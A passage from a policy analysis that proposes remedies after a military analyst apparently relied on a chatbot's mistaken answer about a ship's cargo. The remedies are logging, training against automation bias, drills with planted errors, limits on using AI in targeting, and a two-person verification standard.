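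Keeping logs is also dangerous. A foreign spy who obtained a record of every question American analysts ask could learn what the United States knows and what it is worried about. Some analysts might switch to a tool that leaves no record, either for that reason or because they don't want a supervisor to read their half-formed ideas.

### Training

The United States and the other countries behind the 2023 declaration want training that counters automation bias. Good training might have led the analyst to ask a more neutral question or to look for the chatbot's evidence. Training everyone in the department for two hours would take six million hours of staff time, so it makes sense to begin with the people who write and approve intelligence.

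Lectures about hallucinations probably won't achieve much, because planted errors misled the doctors in the Pakistani experiment despite their training. According to research cited by Defense One, experienced analysts may also stop relying on the "gut feeling" that helps them spot rare exceptions. Training that only teaches people to operate the software could speed this up.

Drills would be better. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show baggage screeners an artificial image of a weapon to test whether they notice it. A command could similarly plant a false claim in a draft report now and then, and count how often the analyst and the reviewer catch it. This would keep them alert and give the Pentagon a badly needed count of how many errors get past its people. A planted claim could escape into circulation, so someone would have to keep a list and remove each one before the report goes out.

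### Limits on chatbots in targeting

Several senators began asking for limits on military AI before the incident became public. In March, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues asked six AI companies what rules governed the Pentagon's use of their models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In July, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, objected to the secrecy around agreements that the Pentagon had announced on 1 May. She told Hegseth that he had a duty to use AI only with "meaningful constraints" (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

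Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists the eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose agreements let the military use their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use". That condition would have made no difference in this case, because it is lawful to make an honest mistake about a ship's cargo and to board a ship on reasonable suspicion during a war.

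Stricter limits on military AI might not have helped either. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the ship case involved neither. A ban on letting chatbots choose targets might also not have applied, because the analyst asked about cargo, and the ship became a target only when officers read the answer.

To cover this case, a rule would have to limit how people use a chatbot's answers. Analysts could ask it anything, but nobody could use its conclusion as evidence for a strike or a boarding until a person had confirmed it from the original documents. Chatbots would still save time on routine work. In urgent cases, though, officers would be tempted to treat a quick look at the documents as confirmation.

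### One verification standard

CNN's sources complained that different parts of the government follow different rules, and the senators want "strong tradecraft standards" for intelligence produced with the help of AI. A short standard could require that, before a report leaves the command, a second person open the document behind any claim that might lead to the use of force. The report would have to name both the document and the person who opened it. Officers who receive a report without those two names would be allowed to make plans and send aircraft to watch, but not to board or shoot.

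In the ship's case, this remedy would have required a colleague in Hawaii to spend perhaps 15 minutes reviewing the intelligence on the manifest. Even if that colleague had been careless, it would have protected CENTCOM, because the staff there would have known whom to call. Of the proposed remedies, it offers the most benefit for the least time. It also works when a person makes the original mistake, so it might have helped with the intelligence on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

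The second person could sign without reading. A command could discourage this by requiring the signatures in its drills with planted errors, so that anyone who signs for a false claim finds out. The exception for emergencies is harder to control, since nearly everything in a war can look like an emergency. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could also waive the standard if it is not in a statute. Congress could prevent that by writing the standard into law, for example in the annual defense bill. It could also require the Pentagon to report how often commanders use the emergency exception.
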